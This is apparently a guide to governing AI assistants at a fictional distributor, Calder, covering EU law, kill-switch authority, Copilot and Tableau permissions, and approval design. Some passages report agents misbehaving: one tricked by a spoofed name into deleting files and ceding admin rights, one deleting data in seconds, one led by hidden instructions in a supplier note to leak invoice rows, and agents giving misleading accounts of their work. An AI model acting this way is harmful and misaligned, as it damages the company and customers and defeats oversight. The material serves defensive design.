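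Having a manager sign off on each score may not exempt an employer from Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to Calder if its managers nearly always promoted the highest scorers. Calder would probably also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to staff, before it started scoring them.

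The planned email agent, which would write to plumbers about their falling orders, is unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category for agents, so the rules depend on what an agent does and whom it affects. For agents in sales and marketing, the paper lists the Act's transparency rules, the GDPR's rules on profiling and the ePrivacy Directive, which covers marketing by email. Calder therefore still has to check whether it may use the plumbers' data this way and whether they have agreed to receive the emails.

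## Deciding who may stop the assistant and who may restart it

The law leaves Calder to decide who may stop its assistants and who may restart them. Perez divides the problem into four questions: what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

He developed them from research on human oversight and applied them to machines that people have long had to stop. On an escalator, anyone can see the danger and anyone may press the stop button. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause a leak, so trained operators shut the process down in a fixed order when a reading crosses a set limit. Railway passengers can raise an alarm, but between stations the driver and controllers decide what happens next because they know where the other trains are.

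### The four questions at Calder

Calder's options for interrupting its planned email agent depend on what the agent is doing. Someone can hold back emails that the agent has drafted but not sent, and the worst result is a late offer. Halting the agent while it merges customer records is riskier, because a customer's orders may end up split between two names. Calder needs to know how long each kind of stop takes to work and what it might break.

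At present, only people who happen to have the right settings in the software can interrupt an assistant. The tenant administrator can turn Copilot off, but nobody has told her whether she may do so in the busiest week of the quarter without asking the sales director. The sales supervisor would probably notice a wrong price sooner but cannot turn Copilot off.

Calder should decide in advance what counts as enough evidence to stop the assistant, because people tend to explain warnings away. Perez describes a gas release in 2014 that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms had sounded in the control room, but the staff blamed the high pressure on a familiar problem with liquid in the pipes. Calder could choose triggers that need no interpretation, such as any discount above 20 percent or the same complaint from two customers.

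Those customers may know more than anyone inside the company. A plumber who is offered a boiler by email at a tenth of its price knows something is wrong before Calder does. Perez found that AI laws and policies rely almost entirely on what the regulated company knows, whereas British law has since 1868 required trains to give passengers a way to alert the crew. Calder can do something similar by sending customers' replies to someone who can pause the agent.

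### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To study how AI systems are stopped in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports on 1,400 incidents. Without seeing the other's answers, each model recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and, if nothing did, whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided some of the hardest cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

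Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, about 80 percent. An apology, a later patch or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from institutions, such as a company that withdrew its product or a court that ordered a halt.

In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 92 percent of these cases for economic harms, 90 percent for societal harms and 83 percent for informational harms. For physical harms the figure was only 20 percent, because the technical means were usually what was missing. The technical means were also missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems.

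The database collects things that went wrong and would seldom include a case where a stop prevented all harm, so the 80 percent figure is not the chance that a company will fail to stop its assistant. The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed his coding of five.

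The finding about authority depends heavily on one rule. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content on platforms as cases of missing legal authority, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases they put in this category. Without those 249 cases, missing authority still outnumbers missing technology by 257 to 126. But Perez accepts that many of them could count as technical failures, and if they all did, missing technology would be more common than missing authority.

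For Calder, the agentic result is the least useful. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the means to stop, 23 were vehicles or robots and six were software agents. The 340 unused stops are closer to its situation, since a company can have a working switch and people entitled to use it and still leave a faulty system running. However, the models' classifications often differed on which cases belonged in that group, and Perez's tie-breaking rule put many of the doubtful ones there.

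### Six candidates for the job

Six kinds of people at Calder could plausibly hold the power to stop the email agent.

| Candidate | What they can see | How fast they can act | Incentive to keep it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT administrator | Settings and usage, but little about whether an email is right | Minutes after someone tells her, though a tenant setting can take up to an hour to work | Small; she hears complaints when a service goes down |
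| Security team | Odd sign-ins and large data transfers, but not a wrong discount | Minutes, including at night if someone is on call | Small; it may stop the agent too readily |
| Content owner (the sales operations manager) | Errors in the dashboard and the data behind it | Quickly for her own data; she cannot turn Copilot off | Large; she proposed the agent |
| Business manager (the sales director) | Sales results and the complaints that reach him | As fast as he can phone someone who has a switch | Largest; his targets depend on sales |
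| Compliance officer | Complaints and records, usually after the event | Hours or days | Smallest; a needless stop costs him nothing |
| Ordinary user (an account manager) | The email itself and the customer's reaction | Seconds, if she has a button | Mixed; the agent saves her work, but its mistakes upset her customers |

Nobody in the table can both see a wrong email early and stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognize a problem and the control to act on it. They also insist that oversight be explicitly assigned, since it does not arise by accident.

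The framework divides the work into layers. Some people correct or halt single outputs as they appear. Others look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system, and compliance staff enforce laws and contracts. At Calder, the sales supervisor would watch the emails, the tenant administrator and the sales operations manager would review a month's errors together, and the compliance officer would check the results against the company's legal duties. The framework is a sensible way to organize the work, but it came out of discussions at a research seminar and is not evidence that this division prevents harm.

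Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that accountability becomes diffuse when several parties handle different parts of an agent's lifecycle, and tells companies to define each party's duties. According to *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the framework also advises companies to tie each agent to a human user or department that authorizes its actions. A named person is the better choice for Calder, because staff need someone specific to call.

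The person who notices a fault also needs a direct way to reach the person who can stop the assistant. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) borrows the management theorist Stafford Beer's idea of an alarm that bypasses the hierarchy and reaches the accountable person unfiltered. Without such an alarm, an account manager's warning might have to pass through the sales operations manager and the sales director, who have the most to lose if the assistant is stopped.

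Some faults happen too fast for any of the six to stop. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a company whose agent gained elevated permissions and carried out a deletion in nine seconds. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale. For such faults, Calder's people have to set limits beforehand, such as a maximum number of record changes per minute, and let software enforce them. Setting those limits is then part of controlling the agent, so the sales director should not be able to raise them alone.

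### One switch or a button for everyone

Calder could let only the tenant administrator stop the agent. She is most likely to know what else depends on it, and IT Brew points out that a shutdown can disrupt services that rely on the AI. A short list of authorized people also makes impostors easier to catch. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Whoever is allowed to stop the agent at Calder should do so through a control that checks their login, not by typing an instruction into the chat.

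The drawback is that an account manager who sees a wrong price go out at 4:55 on a Friday has to find the administrator and convince her to stop the agent, which keeps sending until she does. Giving everyone a stop button would remove that delay if people used it.

People who are able to stop a machine may not do it. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them briefly pulled at him, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

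The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference, but Calder could easily show its staff where the button is and have each of them press it once. Professional training alone does not solve the problem. Pilots must abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 percent of such approaches.

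A stop button that anyone can press is also more likely to be pressed needlessly. An abrupt halt can throw escalator riders off their feet, and Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider died when her clothing got caught. The English rail operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Calder's staff would have to log in, so mistakes are more likely there than pranks.

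Railways reduce the damage by making the alarm's effect depend on where the train is. On current British trains, it applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where passengers can get out safely. Passengers also need to know that someone has heard them. When smoke filled a carriage at London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but saw no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. Calder's button should therefore show at once that the emails are on hold and who is investigating.

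*Distributed Kill Switch*, a wiki page based on a May 2026 talk from the research firm Gartner, proposes a similar compromise for agents. Every member of a team may stop the agent's current task without explaining why at the time, but the wider the stop, the fewer people may order it. The company logs and reviews each stop and, by default, does not punish people for stopping the agent. The evidence is thin, because the page gives only one example, a Chinese maker of car electronics that gave every employee a veto, and nobody has independently confirmed the improvements that the speaker credited to it. The reasoning is still sound, since a person who expects blame for a mistaken stop will wait for more proof before stopping the agent.

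The best arrangement for Calder is to give all 300 dashboard users a button that only holds the agent's unsent emails. The power to stop every assistant in the company should stay with a few people who know what depends on those assistants.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose that stopping the assistant costs Calder $2,000 in staff time and delayed offers, whether or not there is a fault, and that a fault nobody stops costs $50,000. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 4 percent (2,000 divided by 50,000). An account manager who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the prices are wrong should stop the assistant, even though the prices are probably right.

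The general rule is to divide the cost of stopping by the loss that stopping would still prevent. The result varies a lot with circumstances. The $50,000 fault in the table is a batch of 200 emails with wrong prices, and each email costs Calder $250.

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Loss still preventable | Stopping pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day, no emails sent yet | $2,000 | $50,000 | 4% |
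| The busiest week of the quarter | $10,000 | $50,000 | 20% |
| An agent that can also change credit limits | $2,000 | $500,000 | 0.4% |
| 160 of the 200 emails already sent | $2,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| 192 of the 200 emails already sent | $2,000 | $2,000 | Never |
| Nobody available to restart the agent until Monday | $8,000 | $50,000 | 16% |

Each email the agent sends while the supervisor waits for more evidence reduces the loss that a stop can still prevent. By the time the supervisor is certain, it may be too late to prevent any of it. The more power an agent has, the weaker the suspicion needed to justify a stop, so the threshold is much lower for an agent that can change credit limits than for one that only writes to customers.

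The calculation's biggest weakness is that it depends on the chance of a fault, which nobody knows. An account manager looking at one strange email can't tell whether that chance is 2 percent or 6 percent, so the threshold is more useful for choosing triggers in advance than for deciding in the moment. The calculation also treats the stop as completely effective and harmless, which is doubtful when an agent is halfway through merging records.

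Needless stops would also teach some staff not to take the button seriously. If staff stopped the agent whenever the chance of a fault was exactly 4 percent, Calder would break even, but 24 of every 25 stops would be needless, and staff would remember those interruptions. IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. Calder could track its stops the same way and adjust the triggers if nearly all the stops prove needless.

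The calculation also combines costs that fall on different people. If only $10,000 of the $50,000 loss would appear in the sales director's budget, his own threshold is 20 percent, five times the company's. Some of the loss may fall on customers and never appear in Calder's accounts. And if the law requires a company to suspend a system, the company must do so even when the calculation shows that keeping it running would cost less.

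### Many may stop, few may restart

It makes sense to let many people stop the agent but only a few restart it, because a mistaken stop loses Calder some time, while a mistaken restart brings back a fault the company already knew about.

Aviation takes particular care over restarting. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020 but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again. The agency handled the Boeing 787 similarly after two battery incidents in 2013. In both cases, airlines had to show that they had removed the danger, but neither order set a date for the return to service or required the accident investigation to finish first. Calder could apply the same test and restart its agent once someone has fixed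 the fault and checked the fix, even if nobody can fully explain why the model made the mistake.

The rule needs adjusting where stopping the assistant can itself do damage. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown. Only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. This arrangement suits Calder's record edits better than a stop button that anyone can press. Anyone could ask for a halt, and the supervisor or the administrator would let the agent finish its current record before stopping it.

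A strict restart rule is excessive for a small mistake. If an account manager pauses the emails by accident and two senior people have to meet before they can resume, she will hesitate to pause them next time. The supervisor should be able to lift such a pause after confirming that nobody has reported a fault.

More than one person must be authorized to restart the agent. As the table shows, a stop that lasts until Monday because the only authorized person is away costs four times as much and raises the threshold from 4 to 16 percent. A strict restart rule without deputies therefore makes people slower to stop the agent. Calder needs two people to approve a restart after a fault, each with a deputy, and neither should have a sales target.

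If none of them answers, the agent stays off. London's Metropolitan Railway had a similar rule in 1898. Crews placed small explosive charges on the rails to warn approaching trains, and a driver who set one off and then received no further signal had to assume danger.

### Calder's authority table

The table below assigns each decision to a role, but Calder's copy should also list names and phone numbers. The on-call engineer can stop an assistant but not restart one. The agent will draft emails at night but not send them, so that the engineer rarely has to judge a discount during those hours.

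| Decision | Who decides | Deputy at night or during an absence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching an assistant on | Sales director and tenant administrator together | A named deputy for each; never at night | Compliance officer has checked the law and, in Germany, the works council's rights |
| Widening access to more people, data or actions | The same two people | The same deputies; never at night | Update the inventory and the stop triggers first |
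| Monitoring | Sales supervisor for emails and edits; tenant administrator for settings and usage | Second supervisor; on-call IT engineer for automatic alerts | If no supervisor is on duty, the agent sends nothing |
| Overriding one email or edit | Account manager for her own customers; supervisor for any customer | Colleague covering the account | Record what changed and why |
| Pausing the agent's emails | Any of the 300 dashboard users | None needed | No explanation needed at the time |
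| Stopping the agent's record edits | Sales supervisor or tenant administrator, at anyone's request | On-call IT engineer | Let the current record finish unless that would add to the harm |
| Stopping every assistant | Tenant administrator or head of security | On-call IT engineer | Tell the sales director at once, but do not wait for his approval |
| Restarting after a mistaken pause | Sales supervisor | Second supervisor, the next morning | Nobody has reported a fault |
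| Restarting after a fault | Tenant administrator and compliance officer together | A named deputy for each, the next working day | Someone has fixed the fault, tested the fix and answered the person who raised the alarm |

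## Setting the permissions in the dashboard software

Calder's authority table has no effect until someone turns it into settings in the software. Power BI and Tableau both use role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as viewer or workspace administrator, and assigns people to it. When a sales representative moves to the warehouse, the administrator changes her role instead of updating her access to each report separately.

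The usual rule for deciding what a role should include is least privilege, which means giving people only the permissions their work requires. This limits the damage from a careless click or a stolen password. But people often keep permissions they no longer need. A representative who covered for a colleague in finance last year may still be able to open the finance reports. She has probably forgotten about them, but the standalone Copilot can find them for her.

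Calder therefore has to settle two things: who may use the assistant, and what data each of those people may read.

### The four levels in Power BI

Copilot works beside a report only if the tenant, the capacity and the workspace are all set up for it and the user has access to the report.

The tenant administrator controls the main switch, called "Users can use Copilot and other features powered by Azure OpenAI". She can apply it to the whole company or only to chosen security groups, which are named lists of users. Microsoft suggests using these groups to withhold access from people until they finish their training. Calder should create one group for each team, so that it can later remove one team's access without affecting the others.

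Microsoft lists separate tenant settings for creating data agents, creating operations agents and letting outside AI programs query Power BI through MCP. After finding the stock planner's data agent, Calder's administrator could stop staff from creating more without affecting anyone's Copilot. The standalone Copilot also has its own setting, but that Copilot works only if the main switch is on for the tenant, so a capacity administrator cannot turn it back on alone.

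The next level is the capacity, which must be a paid one of size F2 or larger in Fabric, or P1 or larger in Power BI Premium. Microsoft's *Enable Fabric Copilot for Power BI*, an older guide, gives the Fabric minimum as F64, a much larger size. A company that once ignored the main switch because its capacities were too small for Copilot may have gained access to it when the minimum fell.

The exception is a Copilot capacity, which applies to the user instead of the report. According to *Enable Copilot in Microsoft Fabric*, each user can have only one. If administrators assign her to several, the newest registers her usage. Removing her from the newest may move her usage to an older one, so anyone who wants to end her access should check them all.

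The workspace links the report to the capacity. If an administrator moves a workspace to a capacity without Copilot, people lose the assistant for every report in that workspace, unless they have a Copilot capacity.

People who build reports can get around this level. In Power BI Desktop, the program for writing reports on a laptop, an author chooses which workspace supplies Copilot. She needs at least contributor rights in that workspace, but she can publish the report to a different one. An author with those rights in a workspace that has Copilot can therefore use the assistant on a report that Calder intends for a workspace without it.

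Power BI seems to have no Copilot switch for a single report or semantic model. *Enable and Disable Copilot features at the semantic model (dataset) level*, a request on Microsoft's user forum, proposes one because turning Copilot off for a whole organization, workspace or group also removes useful features, such as AI summaries in email subscriptions. The proposed switch would let a model's owner disable the chat but keep the summaries. Until Microsoft adds one, the content owner's main control is over who can open the report and which rows and fields they can read.

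She can also mark a semantic model as "Approved for Copilot", which mainly affects search. According to Microsoft's *Find content with Power BI Copilot search*, a workspace administrator can limit the standalone Copilot's search to approved content. Users can still manually attach an unapproved report they have access to and ask about it. Fabric's data agents always count as approved, even if nobody has reviewed them. The label helps steer people towards well-prepared data, but Calder shouldn't rely on it to keep anything confidential.

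### Who has the last word on Copilot

Delegation means passing control of a setting from a higher administrator to a lower one. Microsoft argues that without it, central administrators become a bottleneck for teams that need to control their own settings. In Fabric, a tenant administrator can delegate a setting to capacities or to domains (groups of related workspaces, such as all those in finance), but not to both. Some settings can then pass down to individual workspaces. The lower administrator's choice overrides the tenant administrator's, but only in the workspaces she is responsible for.

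In May 2024 Microsoft made it compulsory to delegate the main Copilot switch to capacity administrators. Each capacity started with the tenant's setting, but its administrator could change it, and the tenant administrator could not prevent this. Microsoft confirmed at the time that a capacity administrator could turn Copilot on for their capacity even if it was off for the tenant.

On April 25, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that from May 12 tenant administrators would be able to take back control by clearing a checkbox labelled "Capacity admins can enable/disable". Every capacity would then follow the tenant's setting, and capacity administrators would no longer see the switch. Three days later Microsoft withdrew the notice, which it said it had published by mistake.

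The change may therefore not have happened in May 2025, the date Microsoft announced for it. Under Microsoft's current instructions, capacity administrators enable Copilot themselves if the tenant has delegated the setting to them, which suggests that delegation is now optional. Calder's administrator can find out by looking for the checkbox in her portal.

If the checkbox is there, Calder should clear it, because a capacity administrator with delegated control could switch an assistant on alone. The company's authority table requires the sales director and the tenant administrator to agree first. Before clearing the box, the tenant administrator should check each capacity. If Copilot is off for the tenant but on for a capacity, clearing the box removes it for that capacity's users, and Microsoft recommends warning the capacity's administrator beforehand.

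When the tenant administrator takes back control by clearing the box, the capacity administrator can no longer turn Copilot on or off, so Calder has one fewer person who can act when something goes wrong. Calder would prefer to let her stop the assistant without letting her restart it, but Fabric delegates both powers together. The same problem applies to the on-call engineer, because an account that can turn off the tenant's switch can also turn it back on. Calder has to enforce that part of its rule through instructions to staff and regular checks of the audit log.

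A company can keep delegation and still let a tenant administrator change the setting on a single capacity. Microsoft's *Update Capacity Tenant Setting Override* describes a command for this, which is still in preview. The capacity administrator could presumably change the setting back.

Clearing the checkbox affects only the main Copilot switch. Administrators can also manage the setting for operations agents at both the tenant and capacity levels, so Calder should check who controls it before anyone builds the email agent.

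### Permissions in Tableau

In Tableau, the people responsible for a dashboard have more control over its assistant, once a site administrator has turned it on. Tableau Cloud's limit of one user group applies to features such as chart building and data preparation, but not to the dashboard assistant. If marketing and finance both need chart building, the site administrator has to create a group that contains both teams.

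Tableau Server has no such group limit. Tableau warns that turning on AI there enables it for everyone with access to the site, although the dashboard assistant requires further permissions.

Tableau lets someone who only views dashboards use the dashboard assistant under three conditions. The site administrator must have turned the assistant on, its capabilities must be on for the particular dashboard, and the viewer must have both the AI Access and Full Data Query permissions on every workbook (the file that contains the dashboard) where they want to use it.

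The dashboard's author can separately turn on the overview of the dashboard, the insights about its charts and the chat box for questions. She can also leave certain worksheets out of the insights, but users can probably still ask about the same figures, because the chat box queries the underlying data source. If the figures are sensitive, she should turn off the chat box for that dashboard or give it a data source that doesn't contain them.

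The Full Data Query permission needs the most thought. Tableau requires it so that the assistant can query the underlying data. Suppose a dashboard shows monthly revenue by region, and its data source has a row for every order, with the customer's name, the price and the discount. A viewer with both permissions could ask what discount a particular customer received, though the dashboard's author chose to publish only regional totals. Existing data restrictions still apply, so the assistant should not reveal rows that a data policy blocks for that user. But many companies have never needed such a policy, because most viewers could see only the charts.

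If the site administrator allows access requests, the content or project owner has to make this decision when replying to an email. The viewer probably thinks she is asking for a chat box, and a busy owner may approve the request without considering the thousands of orders in the underlying data. Calder's site administrator should leave access requests off until the owners know what Full Data Query allows.

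Tableau's design gives finer control. The owner of a sensitive dashboard can keep the assistant off it without affecting anyone else's dashboards, which a Power BI content owner cannot do. But a company with 50 dashboard owners may have to check the decisions of 50 people.

Microsoft gives ordinary users a switch for AI tools in Teams meetings. Endicott (2026), in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*, reported that the company was simplifying the controls that let a licensed organizer turn off a meeting's AI tools. This suits a meeting because it is short and one person is clearly in charge. The closest equivalent for dashboards is the Tableau author's control over her own dashboard.

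### Five users at Calder

Suppose Calder's tenant administrator has taken back control of the main Copilot switch from the capacity administrators and limited it to two security groups, Copilot Sales and Copilot Finance. The sales dashboard is in a workspace on a paid capacity, but the finance team's credit report is not. Nobody has a Copilot capacity. The table shows who can use Copilot beside a report.

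| User and report | In a permitted group? | Workspace on a paid capacity? | Can open the report? | Can use Copilot there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales representative, sales dashboard | Yes, Copilot Sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales operations manager, sales dashboard | Yes, Copilot Sales | Yes | Yes, and can edit it | Yes, including to change pages |
| Stock planner, sales dashboard | No | Yes | Yes | No, but he can still read the dashboard |
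| Finance analyst, credit report | Yes, Copilot Finance | No | Yes | No |
| New representative, sales dashboard | Yes, Copilot Sales | Yes | No, nobody has given her access yet | No |

The finance analyst could use Copilot on the sales dashboard if she had access to that dashboard. Whether she can use Copilot depends on the report, so an administrator has to consider the person and the report together.

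The next table lists the single change needed to remove the assistant from one person, one team, one dashboard or everyone. The Tableau entries apply if Calder has turned on the dashboard assistant.

| Remove the assistant from | Power BI | Tableau Cloud dashboards |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Take her out of Copilot Sales | Remove her AI Access on the workbook |
| One team | Remove Copilot Sales from the main switch | Remove the team's AI Access on the workbook |
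| One dashboard | No exact equivalent; move it to a workspace without Copilot | Turn off all the assistant's capabilities for that dashboard |
| Everyone | Turn off the main switch for the tenant | Turn off the dashboard assistant for the site |

These changes work only if nothing else gives the person access. If the sales representative also belongs to Copilot Finance because she once helped with a project there, she will still have access after being removed from Copilot Sales. In Tableau, someone who loses AI Access on one workbook may still have it on ten others. Calder can make removal easier by giving Tableau permissions to groups instead of individuals, so one change to a group's membership covers every workbook.

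Turning off the main Power BI switch still leaves Microsoft 365 Copilot's separate route to the same reports.

### Buttons that do nothing

Software often shows an assistant's button to people who cannot use it. In Power BI Desktop, the Copilot button is always visible, even to people without access to a suitable workspace. The online version had a similar fault that was fixed in May 2024, according to Microsoft's *Report Copilot button shows even though Copilot admin setting is off*. Before the fix, some users could still open the Copilot pane after an administrator had turned Copilot off, but they got only an error message.

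The same problem can occur in Microsoft Teams. Asböck (2026), in *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat*, tested what happens when an administrator blocks the Copilot app for certain users. In organizations that have not moved to Microsoft's newer system for managing apps, those users still see Copilot Chat in Teams but cannot use it. He also found error messages in places where he suspects Microsoft forgot that Copilot was built in.

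To check for a dead button, Calder's administrator should sign in with a test account that has the same permissions as the affected user and ask a question with a known answer, such as last month's total revenue. If Copilot fails, she can check the security group, the capacity, the workspace and the report, in that order. The error message may not help much, because Power BI Desktop shows the same message for a workspace on the wrong capacity and for a user without the right permission.

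In Tableau, the assistant's chat box can use data stored inside the workbook, but its overview and insights need a published data source, which is stored separately on the site. If a viewer can ask questions but cannot get a summary, the administrator should check the data source before changing anyone's permissions.

Administrators may also see settings that don't work yet. From April 19, 2024, they could see the option to delegate Copilot to capacities, but Microsoft's *Copilot and Azure OpenAI service capacity setting delegation postponed* warned that it would not work until late May. Anyone who changed the setting and recorded it as done would have been wrong for weeks. The administrator should therefore repeat the test question after every settings change, once the change has had time to take effect. A limit on Copilot's search can take a day.

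### A lower administrator undoes a higher decision

If Calder keeps delegation, a capacity administrator could turn Copilot back on for her own workspaces after the tenant administrator has turned it off. She may have a good reason, or she may not know about the tenant administrator's decision. The tenant's main switch would still be off, so the tenant administrator could easily miss the change.

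She can find it in the audit log, where Microsoft gives each kind of change its own name:

- `UpdatedAdminFeatureSwitch` for the tenant
- `UpdateCapacityTenantSettingDelegation` for a capacity
- `UpdateDomainTenantSettingDelegation` for a domain
- `UpdateWorkspaceTenantSettingDelegation` for a workspace

Calder's administrator should search for the last three every week and compare what she finds with the authority table. Some of the entries will be legitimate. For example, by default Microsoft lets workspace administrators decide whether Copilot's search covers unapproved content, so a change to that setting may only mean that someone wanted an older report to appear in search results.

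Tableau needs a different check because content owners can add people one at a time. For each sensitive workbook, the site administrator should keep a list of who has AI Access and Full Data Query, compare it with the current permissions every month, and ask the owner about any new names.

### The assistant reaches data it should not

This is the most serious of the three errors, and it can happen even when every switch is set correctly. A representative may have permission to read a semantic model only because the dashboard needs it, and nobody expected her to query the model directly. Copilot's search doesn't list semantic models for people who have only view access, but they can attach one to a question manually. She could then ask about any part of the model that her permissions allow, including parts that no chart uses.

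A report in a Copilot workspace may use data stored in another workspace or on another capacity. If Calder turned Copilot off for its finance capacity to protect customers' credit limits, Copilot might still answer questions about those limits through a sales report elsewhere that used the same data. Before relying on a capacity's switch to protect data, the administrator should list every report that uses the data, including reports on other capacities.

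She can test for this error by giving a test account an ordinary representative's roles, attaching the sales model to a chat, and asking for things the representative should not be able to learn, such as the margin on another region's accounts or a named colleague's sales. She should repeat the questions in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the stock planner's data agent, since staff can use those too.

If the assistant answers, Calder should correct the permissions on the data. Turning off the assistant would leave the representative with the same access, and she might reach the data another way. The content owner can apply row-level security, which limits the rows of a table each person can read, or build a smaller model without the sensitive columns. Hiding columns is a weaker fix because, although Copilot's search ignores hidden columns, people keep their permission to read them.

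A refusal is weaker evidence than an answer, because Copilot's replies vary. The administrator should try several wordings and then check the test account's permissions directly. If the account can read the margins, Calder has a problem even if Copilot refused every time.

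## Reviewing the assistant's actions: approvals, logs and warning signs

An agent can misuse access it is supposed to have. Calder's planned email agent needs permission to write to customers, and the same permission lets it send them a wrong price. Someone has to check its work, but nobody can check all of it with equal care, so Calder first has to decide which actions a person should review.

### Sorting actions by consequence and reversibility

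Calder can sort the agent's actions by how much harm a wrong one would do and whether someone could undo it before the harm occurred. A wrong note in a customer's record does little harm, and anyone who spots it can correct it. A wrong credit limit could cost thousands of dollars, and correcting it a week later doesn't bring back goods the customer has already collected.

Undoing a change in the software may not undo its effects. The agent can restore a customer's old delivery address, but this won't help if the van has already left for the new one. Nobody can unsend an email, although a second email may be enough to correct a wrong delivery date. A mistaken offer also does far more damage when it goes to 200 customers than when it goes to one.

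The table sorts ten actions into five levels. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating business agents, similarly divides actions into those a company can automate, those that need confirmation or dual approval, and those it should never delegate.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can someone undo it? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about sales | A user relies on a wrong figure | Yes, by checking the dashboard | Runs freely |
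| Draft an email and hold it | None until someone sends it | Yes | Runs freely |
| Add a note to a customer's record | Minor confusion | Yes | Reviewed afterward |
| Email a customer to confirm a delivery date | An annoyed customer | Partly, with a second email | Reviewed afterward |
| Email one customer a discount of up to 20 percent | About $250 | Not once the customer accepts | One approval, from the account manager |
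| Merge two customer records | Orders under the wrong name | Yes, but slowly | One approval, from the sales supervisor |
| Send the same offer to more than 50 customers | Up to $50,000 for 200 customers | No | Two approvals, from the supervisor and a finance analyst |
| Enter a credit limit that finance has already decided | Unpaid debts | Not once the customer has used it | Two approvals, both from finance |
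| Permanently delete a customer record | Lost order history | No | Never allowed |
| Change its own permissions or limits | Weakens every other control | Perhaps not in time | Never allowed |

The agent may only enter a credit limit that finance staff have chosen, because an agent that assessed a self-employed plumber's credit could count as high-risk under EU law. Both approvers need permission to change credit limits themselves, since Microsoft's operations agent doesn't check whether they have it. Calder should deny the agent permission to take the two forbidden actions, because it might not follow an instruction to avoid them.

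Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse it.

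Calder's agent could make the same mistake by reading customers' margins, building a price list from them and attaching it to an email. To prevent this, Hossain and colleagues propose software that tracks what went into each file. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read while making it, even if the agent used none of it. This will sometimes hold up a harmless file, but it keeps sensitive sources in the file's history. Calder could apply the same rule to its table, so that an email with margins anywhere in its history needs two approvals, whatever its subject.

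### What an approval request must show

An account manager who sees only "Send email to customer?" has nothing to judge. She needs to know exactly what the agent will do, what data it used, who will feel the effects, and whether anyone can undo it. For a discount offer, Calder's request could look like this:

- Action: send the attached email to Marsh Plumbing at 2 p.m., offering 15 percent off boilers until Friday
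- Data used: this customer's orders since January and the current price list
- Who is affected: one customer, a sole trader
- Can it be undone: anyone can cancel before 2 p.m., but nobody can recall the email afterward
- Calder's rule: no discount above 20 percent, and no margins or other customers' data in any email

The last line comes from Hossain and colleagues' interface, which repeats the user's original restriction word for word so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. The interface also shows the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one in one sentence, with links to the events behind it.

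The software should fill in these lines from its own record of what happened, because agents can give misleading accounts of their work. The request should show any gaps in that record. An approval should cover only the version that the account manager saw. If the agent changes the price or the recipient afterward, it needs a new approval.

Many real approval requests fall well short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files. In 31 of them, the request told the user which command the agent would run but not what it would do to the files. In office software, such a request might read "Run workflow CustUpdate3". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that vendors' approval requests show whether the user could recover from the action. If software treats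 all edits as equally risky, users have no reason to take more care with the ones they can't undo.

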